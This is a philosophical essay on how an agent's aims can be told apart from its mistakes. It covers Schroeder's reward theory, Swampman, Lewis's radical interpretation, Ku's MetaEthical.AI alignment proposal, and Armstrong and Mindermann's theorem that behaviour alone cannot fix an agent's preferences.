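### What the brain treats as a reward

Timothy Schroeder starts from neuroscience. On his theory, an organism desires something if it uses representations of that thing to drive reward-based learning, the largely unconscious process that makes us more likely to repeat some actions and less likely to repeat others. *Desire's Own Reasons* summarizes the later version, by Nomy Arpaly and Schroeder, as the view that to desire something is for one's reward system to constitute it as a reward.

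Schroeder locates this process in the brain. When a person perceives that something she desires has come about, the brain areas that represent it signal dopamine cells in the midbrain. These cells send out a widespread signal that strengthens habits, influences what she does next and normally causes pleasure. On this account, action, pleasure and thought are effects of a desire, and any of them may be missing. Someone who is mildly depressed may take little pleasure in her children's visits but want them as much as ever. What a person chooses and what she says she wants are therefore only evidence of her desires, and both may mislead her and others.

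The theory also distinguishes fulfilling a desire from satisfying it. The brain responds to a representation, which may be false. A supporter who mishears the score may feel delighted although her team has lost, but she still wanted it to win. Similarly, Biko may have been delighted with his heap because he represented it as correct. But this only tells us which representation his reward system responded to. We still need another theory to determine what "correct" represented and whether it covered 91.

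Other consequences are harder to accept. A creature that could neither move nor feel could have desires, provided that it could represent things and learn in the right way. A review of Schroeder's book *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews also criticizes his treatment of hunger. Schroeder thinks that we want food only as a means to keeping blood sugar, salt and so on near certain levels, which the brain monitors. The reviewer finds it a stretch to suppose that this is all a hungry child reaching for a roll wants for its own sake. The reviewer adds that dopamine cells respond to novelty and uncertainty, and that 14 per cent of those in the midbrain respond to unpleasant stimuli, such as pain, at least when there seems to be a chance of controlling them. This makes it less clear that the dopamine signal picks out what the creature wants.

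### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning destroys him in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a nearby tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks home, greets Davidson's friends and starts writing philosophy, and nobody notices a difference. Davidson denied that Swampman has thoughts or means anything by his words, because he has no history of dealing with the things they seem to be about. He can't recognise a friend, for instance, since he has never met one.

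Other philosophers have used the case to argue the opposite. According to *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, the intuition that Swampman does have thoughts counts against the theories of Millikan, Papineau, Dretske and Karen Neander, which make a state's content depend on its history. Suppose Swampman goes to the fridge on his first evening for avocado cream and eats a spoonful of wasabi instead. He splutters and goes back for the right jar. If a desire is for what past selection favoured, then Swampman, who has no such past, wasn't trying to get avocado cream and made no mistake, even though Davidson would have been trying to get it and would have made a mistake if he had done exactly the same.

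Defenders of these theories can answer that they are trying to discover what desire really is, as chemists discovered what water is. People could recognise water long before they knew its composition, and their opinions about an imaginary liquid would have been no guide to water's chemistry. This is a fair reply to someone who relies on intuition alone. But Swampman's conduct has the same pattern as ours, including the correction of errors, and we need aims and beliefs to explain it as much as we need them to explain Davidson's. A defender could add that selection includes learning, so Swampman would gradually acquire aims as his actions succeeded. It would still be odd if he wanted avocado cream by the end of the month but not on the first night, though he had looked for it in the same way throughout.

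For Lewis, Swampman has desires from the start, because his inner states cause one another in the right pattern. He also passes Whyte's test if we ask what would end and reinforce his desires, rather than what already has. Schroeder's theory is less definite about him. Swampman has a working reward system, but Schroeder shares Dretske's general approach to the mind. If the content of a representation depends on its history, that system has nothing to treat as a reward.

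### Contraception

A couple want to sleep together and use contraception because they don't want a child. Natural selection presumably favoured sexual desire because it led to children. If that made children the object of the couple's desire, they would be deliberately preventing what they want, which can't be right.

Millikan and Papineau need not accept this conclusion. Sexual desire led to sex, which led to conception, which led to children and grandchildren, and selection depended on every stage. A defender can say that the desire is for sex because that is the stage the desire itself brings about, while the later stages depend on other parts of the body. But this reply faces the same problem as in the case of the bacteria. Certain movements and sensations come before sex, and the defender needs a reason to say that the desire is for sex and not for one of them.

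The couple's desire not to have a child yet raises a different problem, because it may have no history of selection. Perhaps no ancestor ever wanted to put off having children until after finishing a doctorate. The best answer is that selection favoured the whole system that produces action, and that this system does its job by bringing about whatever our desires represent. New desires can then be built from old concepts, as new sentences are built from old words. This seems right, but explaining what the couple want then depends mostly on a theory of concepts.

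Whyte can easily say that the couple's desire to sleep together is fulfilled, since sex with contraception still ends the desire and reinforces what led to the sex. Their desire not to have a child fits his first step badly, because they have to go on wanting this even when they succeed. It must therefore be one of the desires he explains through beliefs, and Chandler's objection applies to those.

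Schroeder's theory gives the most natural account of the couple, who may represent both closeness and childlessness as rewards, whatever evolution favoured. But he treats hunger as aimed at what evolution favoured, a fault he avoids with the couple. A dieter who wants something sweet and drinks artificially sweetened lemonade seems to get exactly what she wanted, even though it does nothing for her blood sugar.

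### Ku's MetaEthical.AI

June Ku has written a functionalist theory of people's values as computer code. The project, MetaEthical.AI, is an attempt to define a goal that an artificial intelligence ought to have. Ku uses David Chalmers's account of when a physical system carries out a computation and Daniel Dennett's idea of explaining a system by treating it as a rational agent.

*Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, Ku's first account of the project, starts by supposing that we have unlimited computing power and a full, fine-grained model of what causes what in the world, including inside adult human brains. With the later outline in *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, the procedure for one brain is roughly this:

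1. Look for decision algorithms that the brain could be carrying out. These are descriptions of an agent in terms of its degrees of belief, its preferences and how it decides. To qualify, an algorithm must come with a translation from states of the brain into states of the algorithm that makes two routes agree. We can let the brain run and then translate the result, or translate first and then run the algorithm, and we must always reach the same decision.
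2. Choose the algorithm that best meets several further requirements. It should compress the brain's causal workings, which means describing them much more briefly than a list of every neural event would. It should be charitable, so that the agent comes out with coherent beliefs and takes sensible means to its ends. And it should explain as much of the brain as possible.
3. Give the algorithm's symbols a meaning. The simplest ones stand for sense data, such as a particular sensation of red, and each refers to its own occurrence. More complex symbols combine these by logic and causation. A person can think about an apple, for example, because her reasoning makes most sense if one of her symbols means something like "the cause of these sensations".
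4. Find the agent's higher-order preferences, which are about what to value and how to decide. Someone may prefer, for instance, not to hold values that depend on ignorance.
5. Simulate every way the agent might go on from here. Give more weight to the continuations that are more likely, that better satisfy the agent's own higher-order criteria, and that introduce fewer unrelated changes in what it values.
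6. Combine the values of all these continuations into one set, much as a voting rule combines the preferences of many voters. Ku calls the result the agent's rational utility function.

A further stage expresses each person's values in terms of the things in the world that those values refer to, then combines the results for different people.

The mother who gave her two children equal help would have said that she thought it fair. In the first two steps, her choice and her words are only part of what the algorithm has to explain. It may explain the choice by a false belief, and it treats her words as one more thing her brain produces. In the later steps, her present view of fairness counts for little unless her own standards support it. If she also had a higher-order preference for taking differences between people into account when they affect how well people do, most of the heavily weighted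 continuations would presumably favour giving more help to the child who struggled. Both her choice and her claim that it was fair would then have been wrong by a standard she already held.

This gives Ku a better answer than Railton has to Enoch's question about why we should idealise. The improved self has authority over the mother because it follows criteria she already uses. But the first three steps describe the aims she had at the time, while the last three describe the values she would reach, so they give different answers to the question of what she was trying to do. Even if her standards would have led her to change her mind about fairness, it doesn't follow that she was aiming at the new kind of fairness all along.

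### What commenters objected

One commenter asked how Ku could tell a distortion of someone's values from a value, since people may disagree about whether something is a bias or a taste. Ku replied that a distortion is any change in values that doesn't come from satisfying the agent's higher-order criteria, and that noise and associations are likely examples. The commenter also thought that distortions make people who they are, so removing them would leave everyone alike. Ku doesn't expect this, because people's higher-order criteria may differ too.

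The reply gives a definition, but the definition depends heavily on those criteria, and some people may have hardly any or have ones that conflict. Carlsmith worried that a woman's final values might depend on which book she read first. Ku's procedure avoids this by counting both possible versions of her and combining their values. It therefore gives an answer where Carlsmith thought there might be none, but that answer depends partly on how Ku, rather than the woman, chose to weight and combine the two versions.

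Another commenter found a technical gap. If the procedure only ranks outcomes, it doesn't determine whether to prefer the middle outcome or an even chance of the best and the worst. Ku agreed, and said that the rankings would have to cover gambles as well as outcomes. The compromise among rankings also depends on which outcomes we count as the same. Ku assumed that the list of possible outcomes was given.

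A later exchange concerned how much of an aim is inside the head. A commenter compared a person with a thermostat that opens and closes a switch. The thermostat's inner workings are the same whether the switch controls a heater or an air conditioner, so nobody can tell from them alone whether it is for warming a room or cooling it. Ku answered that the simplest systems represent only their own sensory states, and that people can represent more by reasoning about what causes their sensations. On this approach, Swampman can want coffee on his first day, since his reasoning has the same structure as Davidson's. The thermostat doesn't reason about causes, so Ku can accept that nothing inside it is about the temperature of a room.

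The same commenter then imagined a being that could predict every event in a brain from the laws of physics. Such a being would have no use for beliefs or desires, so the commenter asked for whom Ku's algorithm was meant to be the better explanation. Ku holds that desires are real because physical states play the role of desires. That answers someone who thinks only particles exist, but it doesn't fully answer the commenter, because brevity and charity are standards for judging descriptions, and somebody has to decide how much each should count. Many assignments of preferences can fit the same agent, so this decision may affect what the agent's aims turn out to be.

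The assumptions also make the procedure impractical. One part, which measures how far a description could possibly be shortened, can't be computed at all, though Ku suggests an approximation. The rest could in principle be computed, but Ku expects it to take an absurdly long time. Ku wrote the procedure anyway, reasoning that a machine using rough methods to work out what people value needs an accurate definition of what it is approximating. The definition may be useful for that, but nobody has run it on a brain to see whether it gives sensible answers.

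### How Biko reached his verdict

Two Pebblesorters might both accept a heap of 91 because they check heaps only by trying to divide them by two, three and five. The first has a general idea of a heap that nobody can divide into equal rows, and he uses the three checks because he falsely believes that any divisible heap will fail one of them. The second has no such idea. When a heap passes the checks, he feels that it is correct, and the checks aren't supposed to track anything further in his mind.

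On a functionalist view, the first Pebblesorter has made a mistake and the second hasn't. The first is mistaken even if he is so proud of his heap that he would refuse to look at seven rows of thirteen, or would look and shout that they proved nothing. Richard worried that no test could show that a stubborn agent was wrong about what it was trying to do. The stubborn Pebblesorter is wrong because he still uses his own standard for other heaps, and his pride keeps him from applying it to this one.

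This is the most convincing account so far of how Biko could have been mistaken. The general idea could have been the standard that guided him, even if he couldn't put it into words. But we can't tell from the story which of the two he was. None of the Pebblesorters could explain what made a heap correct, which fits both. By Whyte's first step, the heap of 91 would be a success, because Biko was content with it and would presumably have built another. The history of small heaps fits either standard, and so would a short description of his behaviour.

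Looking inside his head might not settle the question either. Suppose we found a general idea of equal rows that influenced him on most days, and a fondness for 91 that always overrode it. We could describe him as wanting prime heaps and having a weakness for 91, or as wanting heaps that are prime or contain 91 pebbles. Both would fit the same causes and effects, and the first is more appealing mainly because it makes better sense of him.

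## Aims as the reasons that make sense of conduct

Some philosophers think that preferring to credit Biko with a weakness for 91 is more than a matter of taste. On their view, an agent has whichever aims and beliefs best show its conduct to be reasonable, and having an aim consists in nothing more than that.

### Radios and mud

Warren Quinn imagined a man who tries to turn on any radio that he sees is off. The man doesn't want to hear music, the news or anything else. Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, stress that this isn't a reflex. He will go into a room if he believes there are radios in it, but not if he believes they are wired to explosives. So his disposition combines with his beliefs in the way Smith thought was enough for a desire. But he feels no attraction to turning radios on and sees no point in it. Quinn concluded that the disposition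 might cause him to turn on a radio without giving him any reason to.

Smithies and Weiss argue that the man doesn't even want to turn the radios on:

1. If someone has a reason to do something, it must be reasonable for him to believe, on reflection, that he has one.
2. When the man asks himself why he is doing this, he finds only that he keeps doing it, which is no argument for doing it again.
3. So he has no reason to turn on radios.
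4. A desire gives the person who has it at least some reason to act on it.
5. So he has no desire to turn on radios.

The fourth step is open to doubt. In *Defending the motivational theory of desire*, Pineda-Oliva argues that motivation is enough for a desire, even in this example. On that view, the man does want the radios on, but it is a pointless thing to want. That may be right about the word "desire". But saying that he wants the radios on only repeats what we have seen him do, and when we ask what somebody is trying to achieve, we usually hope to learn what he sees in it.

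The same problem arises when people say what they want. In Anscombe's example, a man says he wants a saucer of mud. He might want to look for insect eggs in it or put it on a rash. If he has no such reason, we still don't know what he is after, however sincere he is.

Gosling, in *Desirability Characterisations*, explains Anscombe's view with a farmer who is going to market to buy a Jersey cow. He wants the cow because any farm like his could do with one. It would be absurd to ask why he wants something he could do with, because his answer already describes the cow as desirable. Anscombe allows for some error. In a passage that *On Desiring the Desirable* (2009) quotes, she says that an agent may falsely believe that a thing is good in a certain way, but that the way he has in mind must really be one of the ways of being good. So the man with the rash may be wrong to think that mud will heal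 his skin, but he is right that health is worth having.

Gosling doubts that people's reasons always reach this far. A man on holiday looks for a restaurant because he wants breakfast, and has no answer ready when asked what is good about breakfast. If pressed, he may agree that it keeps him going through the morning, but he had never thought of that, so it wasn't why he went looking. Other people do value breakfast for its own sake, and Gosling suggests that we could recognise them by how scandalised they would be at the question. The Pebblesorters would surely be scandalised if asked what is good about correct heaps, while the radio man, if asked what is good about what he does, would be as puzzled as we are.

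### Interpreting Karl from scratch

Donald Davidson's problem of radical interpretation is how an interpreter could come to understand a speaker while knowing nothing at first about his language or beliefs. In a passage quoted in *A New Approach to Charity*, Davidson takes as his basic evidence the speaker's attitude of accepting certain sentences as true. But which sentences a speaker accepts depends on both what they mean and what he believes. If a sailor uses one word for salmon and whales, he may think whales are fish, or his word may mean any large creature that swims. The interpreter therefore has to work out meanings and beliefs together, relying on charity, the rule of preferring ascriptions that make the agent reasonable. In Davidson's words, the interpreter tries to find the speaker consistent, "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good".

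Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, set a larger problem about a man called Karl. The interpreter knows every physical fact about Karl, including his history and how he would move in other circumstances, and has to work out what he believes, what he desires and what his sentences mean. Nobody could know this much, but Lewis wasn't proposing a way to find out about people. He wanted to know how the physical facts about Karl settle the others, and he suggested six constraints:

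- **Charity:** Karl believes and desires what he ought to, given the life he has had.
- **Rationalization:** His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what his body does. Of the things he could do, he does the one with the highest expected utility.
- **Truthfulness:** He and the people he talks to share a convention of telling the truth. For example, he wants to utter his word for "lion!" only when a lion is present, and he believes that they want the same.
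- **Generativity:** A finite and reasonably simple set of rules gives his sentences their meanings.
- **Manifestation:** Unless he has a reason to deceive people, the sentences he is disposed to utter normally express what he believes.
- **Triangle:** He has the same beliefs and desires whether we state them in his language or in ours.

Lewis took these constraints from common sense, as he did the platitudes in his account of functional roles. He preferred to apply charity and rationalization first, treating Karl's speech as just more behaviour to make sense of, and to work out Karl's language afterwards. He thought Davidson's method put too much weight on language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson held that only human beings have beliefs and desires of the relevant kind, because having them requires a language.

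Rationalization alone does very little to settle an agent's aim. If Karl's arm goes up, we can suppose that he wanted it to go up at that moment, and we can likewise interpret everything he does as the best way to get what he wants. Charity is supposed to exclude this interpretation, because wanting one's arm in the air for no reason is as odd as wanting a saucer of mud.

A crude kind of charity would give Karl our own beliefs and desires wherever the other constraints allowed it. Lewis thought it more charitable to allow for the life Karl has led. He proposed that there must be some method of learning from evidence, *M*, and some set of basic values, *V*, that Karl and we have in common:

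- *M* applied to our evidence yields roughly our beliefs, and *M* applied to Karl's evidence yields roughly Karl's beliefs.
- *V* applied to our beliefs yields roughly our desires, and *V* applied to Karl's beliefs yields roughly Karl's desires.

"Roughly" leaves room for differences in upbringing. Karl may never have learned to beware of hasty generalisations, or he may have learned to like raw eel. Under the rule, we also ascribe to him the mistakes that we would have made with his evidence and training.

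### Whether there is a further fact

Daniel Dennett uses the term "intentional stance" for predicting something's behavior by treating it as a reasonable agent. For example, we can predict a chess computer's next move by supposing that it wants to win and working out what a good player would do in its position. On Dennett's view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, ascribing mental states is appropriate when it supports successful predictions. Most philosophers who explain action by its mental causes disagree, because they think the agent must also have inner states that represent what it wants.

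On Dennett's view, if two interpretations of an agent predict its behaviour equally well, no further fact makes one true and the other false. Suppose that Biko would never have looked at seven rows of thirteen. We can predict this by supposing that he wanted prime heaps and was too proud to check 91, or that he wanted heaps that are prime or contain 91 pebbles and so had nothing to check. If these interpretations also agree about everything else he would do, Dennett's view implies that there is no fact about which kind of heap he wanted.

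Lewis agreed that some questions about what people want have no answer. This could happen when no interpretation of a person fits all the constraints perfectly and several imperfect ones balance the constraints differently. He suggested that the confused desires of a compulsive thief might be like this. But he refused to accept that two interpretations could both fit perfectly and still disagree about what someone wants. If anyone proved that they could, he would conclude that we hadn't yet found all the constraints. He offered this as a creed, without claiming to have shown it.

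### Williams's version

Robert Williams imposes a stronger constraint. Williams (2020), in *The Metaphysics of Representation*, builds up an agent's mind and language in three layers:

1. Perceptions and intentions are about things that the agent can sense or handle. We can explain this in terms of causes and functions, without mentioning beliefs or desires.
2. The correct interpretation of the agent's beliefs and desires is the one that makes the states guiding its actions most rational, given what it has perceived.
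3. Words and sentences get their meanings from the attitudes that people conventionally use them to express.

What the second layer settles about an agent's wants depends heavily on what "rational" means. Suppose Sally sees a ripe tomato and picks it. We could interpret her as believing that a lump of mud is hanging there and wanting a lump of mud. These attitudes fit together and would make sense of what she does. But she has seen a tomato, and she has a reason to want something she can eat. Williams therefore requires an interpretation to make her as responsive as possible to the reasons there are, both in what she believes and in what she does.

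This requirement also applies to things that are far away. Sally will only ever perceive and handle what is in a limited region around her. It would be wrong to interpret her as believing that the world stops just beyond that region, because nothing she has seen gives her any reason to think so. This is true even if we could adjust the desires we attribute to her so that she was entirely consistent and would still have done everything she did.

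### When charity ascribes a mistake

The interpretation that makes an agent most reasonable overall may still include a mistake. Suppose that the man who boarded the number 12 bus to get to the hospital, after it had stopped going there, was carrying grapes and a get-well card. If he wanted to visit a patient and believed that the bus still went to the hospital, it makes sense that he brought the gifts and looked alarmed when the bus turned away. His false belief is also easy to excuse, because the bus had gone there until the previous month. If we supposed instead that he just wanted a ride on the number 12, we would not have to ascribe a false belief to him, but he would have had no reason to bring the gifts or to look alarmed.

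If Biko made a mistake, it is just as easy to excuse. Anyone who had grown up with heaps of fewer than 49 pebbles would have good evidence that checking for twos, threes and fives was enough. By Lewis's rule, we can therefore ascribe to Biko the false belief that nobody could divide 91, because we might well have believed it in his place. But we can also interpret him in ways that don't require a false belief:

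| What Biko wanted | What he believed about 91 | What is unreasonable about him |
|---|---|---|
| A prime heap | Nobody can divide it (false) | He trusted three checks that had always worked |
| A heap that doesn't divide into twos, threes or fives | It doesn't divide into any of these (true) | He minded fives but not sevens, for no reason |
| A heap that is prime or contains 91 pebbles | It contains 91 pebbles (true) | He made an exception for one size, for no reason |

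The last two interpretations attribute a peculiar desire to Biko to avoid attributing a false belief to him. It is hard to see why he would care whether a heap divides into fives but not whether it divides into sevens. If he wanted a heap that nobody could divide, his three checks all had the same point. Attributing one excusable false belief to him therefore makes the rest of his conduct more reasonable, so on this view he wanted a prime heap and failed to build one, although he chose his heap and sincerely praised it. Lewis's idea that some aims are more eligible than others also favours primes, but for a different reason. On the present view, the objection to "prime or 91" is that an arbitrary exception is hard to justify, whether or not primes are a natural category.

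This argument depends on using reasonableness as the standard. Siantonas (2023) instead proposes that the correct interpretation of an agent is the one on which it is best disposed to know things. That seems to favour the rule about twos, threes and fives, because Biko knew that his heap was correct if he was aiming to follow that rule, but only thought he knew if he was after primes.

A charitable interpretation may also credit an agent with better reasons than it had. The Pebblesorter who had only the three checks, and no general idea of equal rows, would also be more reasonable if he wanted a heap that nobody could divide, but nothing in his mind corresponds to that desire. Gosling points out a similar danger in another of Anscombe's cases, where someone stands on his toes just to see if he can reach a spot on the wall. If stretching gives him a pleasant tingle, that would have been a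 good reason to stretch, but it wasn't his reason, because he didn't expect it.

A defender can require that the reasons that justify the conduct also cause it, as Davidson thought they must when someone acts for a reason. This rules out the tingle and acquits the Pebblesorter who has no idea of equal rows. But then we can't settle Biko's aim just by asking what would make him most reasonable. We also need the functionalist's facts about what was going on inside him.

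### Biko and others of his kind

In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) decided that he had been wrong to interpret Karl in isolation. He compared Karl with a mass-produced calculator. In a normal calculator of this model, a certain hardware state stores a particular number in a register. A defective calculator may enter the same state without the usual effects. Lewis thinks we should still say that it has the number stored, because that is what the state does in calculators of its kind. In the same way, Karl might want fame even if the best interpretation of him alone would leave this out, because he is in the state that counts as wanting fame in people generally.

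Blackburn had to appeal to the makers' intentions to explain why only one of his two identical calculators was malfunctioning, but Biko has no maker. Lewis can explain Biko's aim by appealing only to other Pebblesorters. What later Pebblesorters did about 91 and 1957 makes the most sense if they wanted prime heaps. If Biko was in the same inner state as they were, then on Lewis's view he wanted prime heaps too. Their conduct would then help settle his aim, not just provide indirect evidence of it.

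This depends on whom we count as Biko's kind. If we group him with every Pebblesorter in history, he may be an exception among people who want primes. If we group him only with his contemporaries, he may not be, because his admirers built heaps of 91 too. Lewis accepted that there may be no right choice of group, and that what Karl wants is then partly indeterminate. He also took seriously the objection that Karl's state of mind shouldn't depend on what happens in other people. He thought some dependence was acceptable because it allows a mental state, in exceptional cases, not to play its usual role.

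### Whose reasons?

Interpreting people charitably involves relying on our own opinion of what they ought to desire, so charity may seem to let interpreters write their own values into the people they interpret. Lewis agreed that we rely on our own opinion when we interpret Karl, but he thought it would be no better to rely on an opinion we don't hold.

This is a good answer for an interpreter, who has to rely on some opinion, but it is less satisfactory if charity is supposed to settle what Karl wants. Suppose Karl lives alone on an island and turns every visitor away. An interpreter who values solitude concludes that he wants to be alone. Another sees no value in solitude and concludes that he is afraid of catching a disease. We might find out who was right by seeing whether he would welcome a visitor he knew to be healthy. But if nothing Karl would do could decide between them, and each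 interpreter's own values set the standard, then both interpretations are correct even though they disagree about what he wants.

Williams can avoid this result because his standard is the reasons there actually are. If solitude is worth having, an interpreter who doesn't see this may be wrong about Karl. But Williams has to assume that there are facts about what people have reason to believe and do, and he doesn't try to explain these facts in other terms. Anyone who denies these facts exist would have to reject his account or conclude that nobody wants anything.

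In *Normative Reference Magnets*, Williams also uses this approach to explain why people with very different moral opinions can still mean the same thing by "wrong". His explanation relies on assumptions about what really is right and wrong. Roughly, people who avoid what they call wrong, and blame others for doing it, are presumably most reasonable if "wrong" refers to what there is real reason to avoid. A similar explanation can't show that Biko and the scholars who rejected his heap meant the same thing by "correct" despite disagreeing about 91, because there is apparently no real reason to build prime heaps rather than any others.

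### Strange and bad aims

The lack of any such reason points to another objection, that an interpreter who relies on charity may be unable to recognise an agent whose aims are strange or bad. Lewis's rule requires Karl to roughly share our basic values. The Pebblesorters seem to share none of them, since they care only about heaps. Strictly applied, the rule would imply that they have no desires, or that they build heaps in a misguided attempt to get something we also value.

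A defender can reply that charity is only one constraint among several, and that the correct interpretation need only be the most reasonable one available. To explain a nuclear war over a heap of 1957 pebbles by ordinary human desires, we would have to ascribe wildly false beliefs to two countries. That would make the Pebblesorters less reasonable than they are if they care about heaps. The same goes for the madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war. If he has found out which button to press and bribed the guard, it isn't charitable to suppose that he was mistaken about what the button does.

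This reply is convincing, but it weakens the argument from the radio man. If no better interpretation of him is available, then perhaps he does want the radios on, however pointless that is. The defender could say that we can ascribe an aim to an agent only if our interpretation makes at least some sense of him, and that the radio man falls below this minimum. But the defender would then have to explain where the minimum lies and why the Pebblesorters are above it. Smithies and Weiss would presumably point to feelings, since the Pebblesorters are strongly attracted to correct heaps and the radio man isn't attracted to anything about radios.

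The objection is harder to answer when a bad aim and a decent one fit an agent's conduct about equally well. Russell's punishers claimed to want reform, but he thought they wanted to hurt people. If they would keep punishing even after accepting that punishment reformed nobody, the principle of charity itself supports Russell's interpretation, because a desire for reform no longer makes sense of what they do.

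But the punishers might reject any evidence against harsh punishment. We could then describe them as wanting reform and being unreasonable about the evidence, or as wanting to hurt people and using reform as an excuse. Charity favours whichever description makes them more reasonable, so we have to decide whether a cruel desire is less reasonable than a stubborn false belief. When his constraints conflict, Lewis advises only that we balance them as best we can.

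## Whether behaviour can separate an aim from a mistake

Charity alone may not tell us whether Russell's punishers want reform or want to hurt people. Perhaps we could tell if we knew what they would do in every possible situation, including what they would say when asked. If choices or dispositions to act settle aims, complete knowledge of an agent's behaviour ought to be enough. Functionalists, however, can accept that two agents might behave alike in every situation and still want different things.

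Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that even complete knowledge of an agent's behaviour cannot rule out any aim unless we also assume something about how the agent turns its aims into actions. They were studying inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program infers an agent's aims from its behaviour. Such programs usually treat the agent's mistakes as random. But people also make systematic mistakes, so a program has to infer their aims and their mistakes together.

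### The theorem

The result uses three terms:

- A policy, π, gives the agent's action in every situation it could be in, including situations that never arise. A situation can include everything that has happened so far.
- A reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. It represents what the agent is after.
- A planner, p, takes a reward function and returns a policy. It contains all the agent's reasoning, along with its false beliefs and biases.

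A planner p and a reward function R are compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. For the man who boarded the number 12 bus, R assigns a high value to reaching his friend in hospital, p uses last month's timetable, and under π he boards the bus. We observe only π and want to know R.

The theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof is very short:

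1. Take any policy π and any reward function R.
2. Let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives.
3. Then p(R) = π.

So there is a planner that would lead a man who wanted to avoid hospitals to board the number 12 with grapes and a get-well card. The planner in the proof is very odd, because it produces the same behaviour whatever the agent's aim, but some less odd planners also make unlikely aims fit what the agent does.

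More observation doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes that we know the whole policy. In this respect the problem is worse than two that researchers already knew about. Doubling every reward changes neither what an agent should do nor what it prefers. Two different aims may recommend the same actions in one environment, but if the agent always acts optimally, we can tell many of them apart by watching it in other environments. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that once the agent may be irrational, even watching it in every environment may not be enough.

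This matters to anyone who wants to help the agent. The regret of a course of action is how far it falls short of the best one available, according to some reward function. Using a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever a helper does, the agent might have an aim for which the helper's regret is at least half the largest possible.

### Two heaps and two actions

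Suppose Biko only ever faces a heap of 90 or 91, and can keep it or scatter it. His policy is to scatter 90 and keep 91. The first three rows of the table are what Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate pairs, and the fourth is the explanation most readers of the story would give.

| Planner | Scatter 90 | Keep 90 | Scatter 91 | Keep 91 | How the planner chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | It follows Biko's policy whatever the rewards are |
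| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | It takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | It takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| Mistaken about sevens | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | It takes the higher reward at 90 and, by mistake, the lower at 91 |

In the first row, Biko wants nothing, and his planner has him scatter 90 and keep 91. In the second row, each action he takes is worth 1 and the alternative is worth 0, so the greedy planner picks what he does. In the third row, each action he takes is worth −1 and the alternative is worth 0. The anti-greedy planner picks the action with the lowest value, so it also has him scatter 90 and keep 91. In the fourth row, he wants prime heaps and goes wrong at 91. All four pairs make the same predictions about him.

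Under the first two pairs, Biko makes no mistakes, because he could never have done better by their rewards. Under the third, everything he does is a mistake. Only the fourth meets the error requirement in the way we wanted, because under it he usually succeeds and sometimes fails.

The degenerate pairs also resemble positions discussed earlier. The greedy pair is the strict choice view, on which Biko wanted to do whatever he did. The indifferent pair resembles Quinn's radio man, who has a habit of acting and sees no point in it. And since every reward function fits every policy, no behaviour could refute Penner's view that everyone wants what is really good.

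Counting planners doesn't help us choose between aims. If we ignore the sizes of the rewards and ask only which action is better for each heap, there are four possible aims and four possible policies, so there are 4⁴ = 256 planners. For each aim, exactly 64 planners lead to what Biko does. An observer who starts by treating all the planners as equally likely would therefore learn nothing about his aim from watching him.

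### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Scientists often face several theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. It would be natural to do the same here, since a planner that has Biko reliably choosing what he likes least seems needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. By this measure, the degenerate pairs do very well:

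1. Anyone who has a compatible pair can get the policy from it in one short step, by applying the planner to the reward function. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Anyone who has the policy can build each degenerate pair from it in a few short steps. For the greedy pair, the program gives 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, and then picks the highest number.
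3. So each degenerate pair is nearly as simple as the simplest compatible pair. If the steps add at most c to the length of a program, then it is within c of the minimum.

A similar argument shows that simplicity can't distinguish an aim from its opposite. For any planner p, we can define a planner −p that does with each reward function what p would do with the reversed one. Then −p and −R produce the same policy as p and R, and they add little more than two minus signs to the description. For example, describing someone as wanting to harm the poor and being fairly bad at it is almost as simple as describing her as wanting to help them and being fairly good at it.

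A program's length also depends on the language it is written in. In some possible languages, the explanation we find sensible is a single symbol and all the others are enormously long. Switching between two languages changes the lengths by at most a fixed amount, but depending on the pair, that amount can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which steps such as reversing a reward function are short. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. One could choose a language that makes human aims easy to state, but then the choice of language, rather than simplicity, would determine which explanation is selected.

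Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not help either, because the indifferent pair runs about as quickly as the policy does. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but one could build other degenerate pairs that use the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in the rest.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to state how strong each of our biases is. For example, people will pay more or less for goods depending on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a bias. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky studied choices like those that troubled Savage, people gave different answers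 about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

This part of the case is a conjecture and is weaker than the rest. It shows that the sensible explanation is complicated, but human behaviour is complicated too. If people do act on desires and biases, the shortest program for their behaviour might work by computing them, and the sensible pair would then be about as simple as any other. Even then, it would be hardly any simpler than its own reversal, so simplicity would still be a poor guide to whether somebody wants a thing or its opposite.

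Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need normative assumptions. These are assumptions about which aims are likely or what counts as roughly rational, and we can't get them from observation alone. People must already share some of them, since they often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the need for these assumptions with Hume's point that we can't infer what ought to be from what is. The comparison fits the planner, since calling part of someone's reasoning a bias means judging it by a standard. It is a little misleading for aims, because what Biko wants is a fact about Biko, and he may want something that nobody ought to want.

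### Inferring aims and errors together

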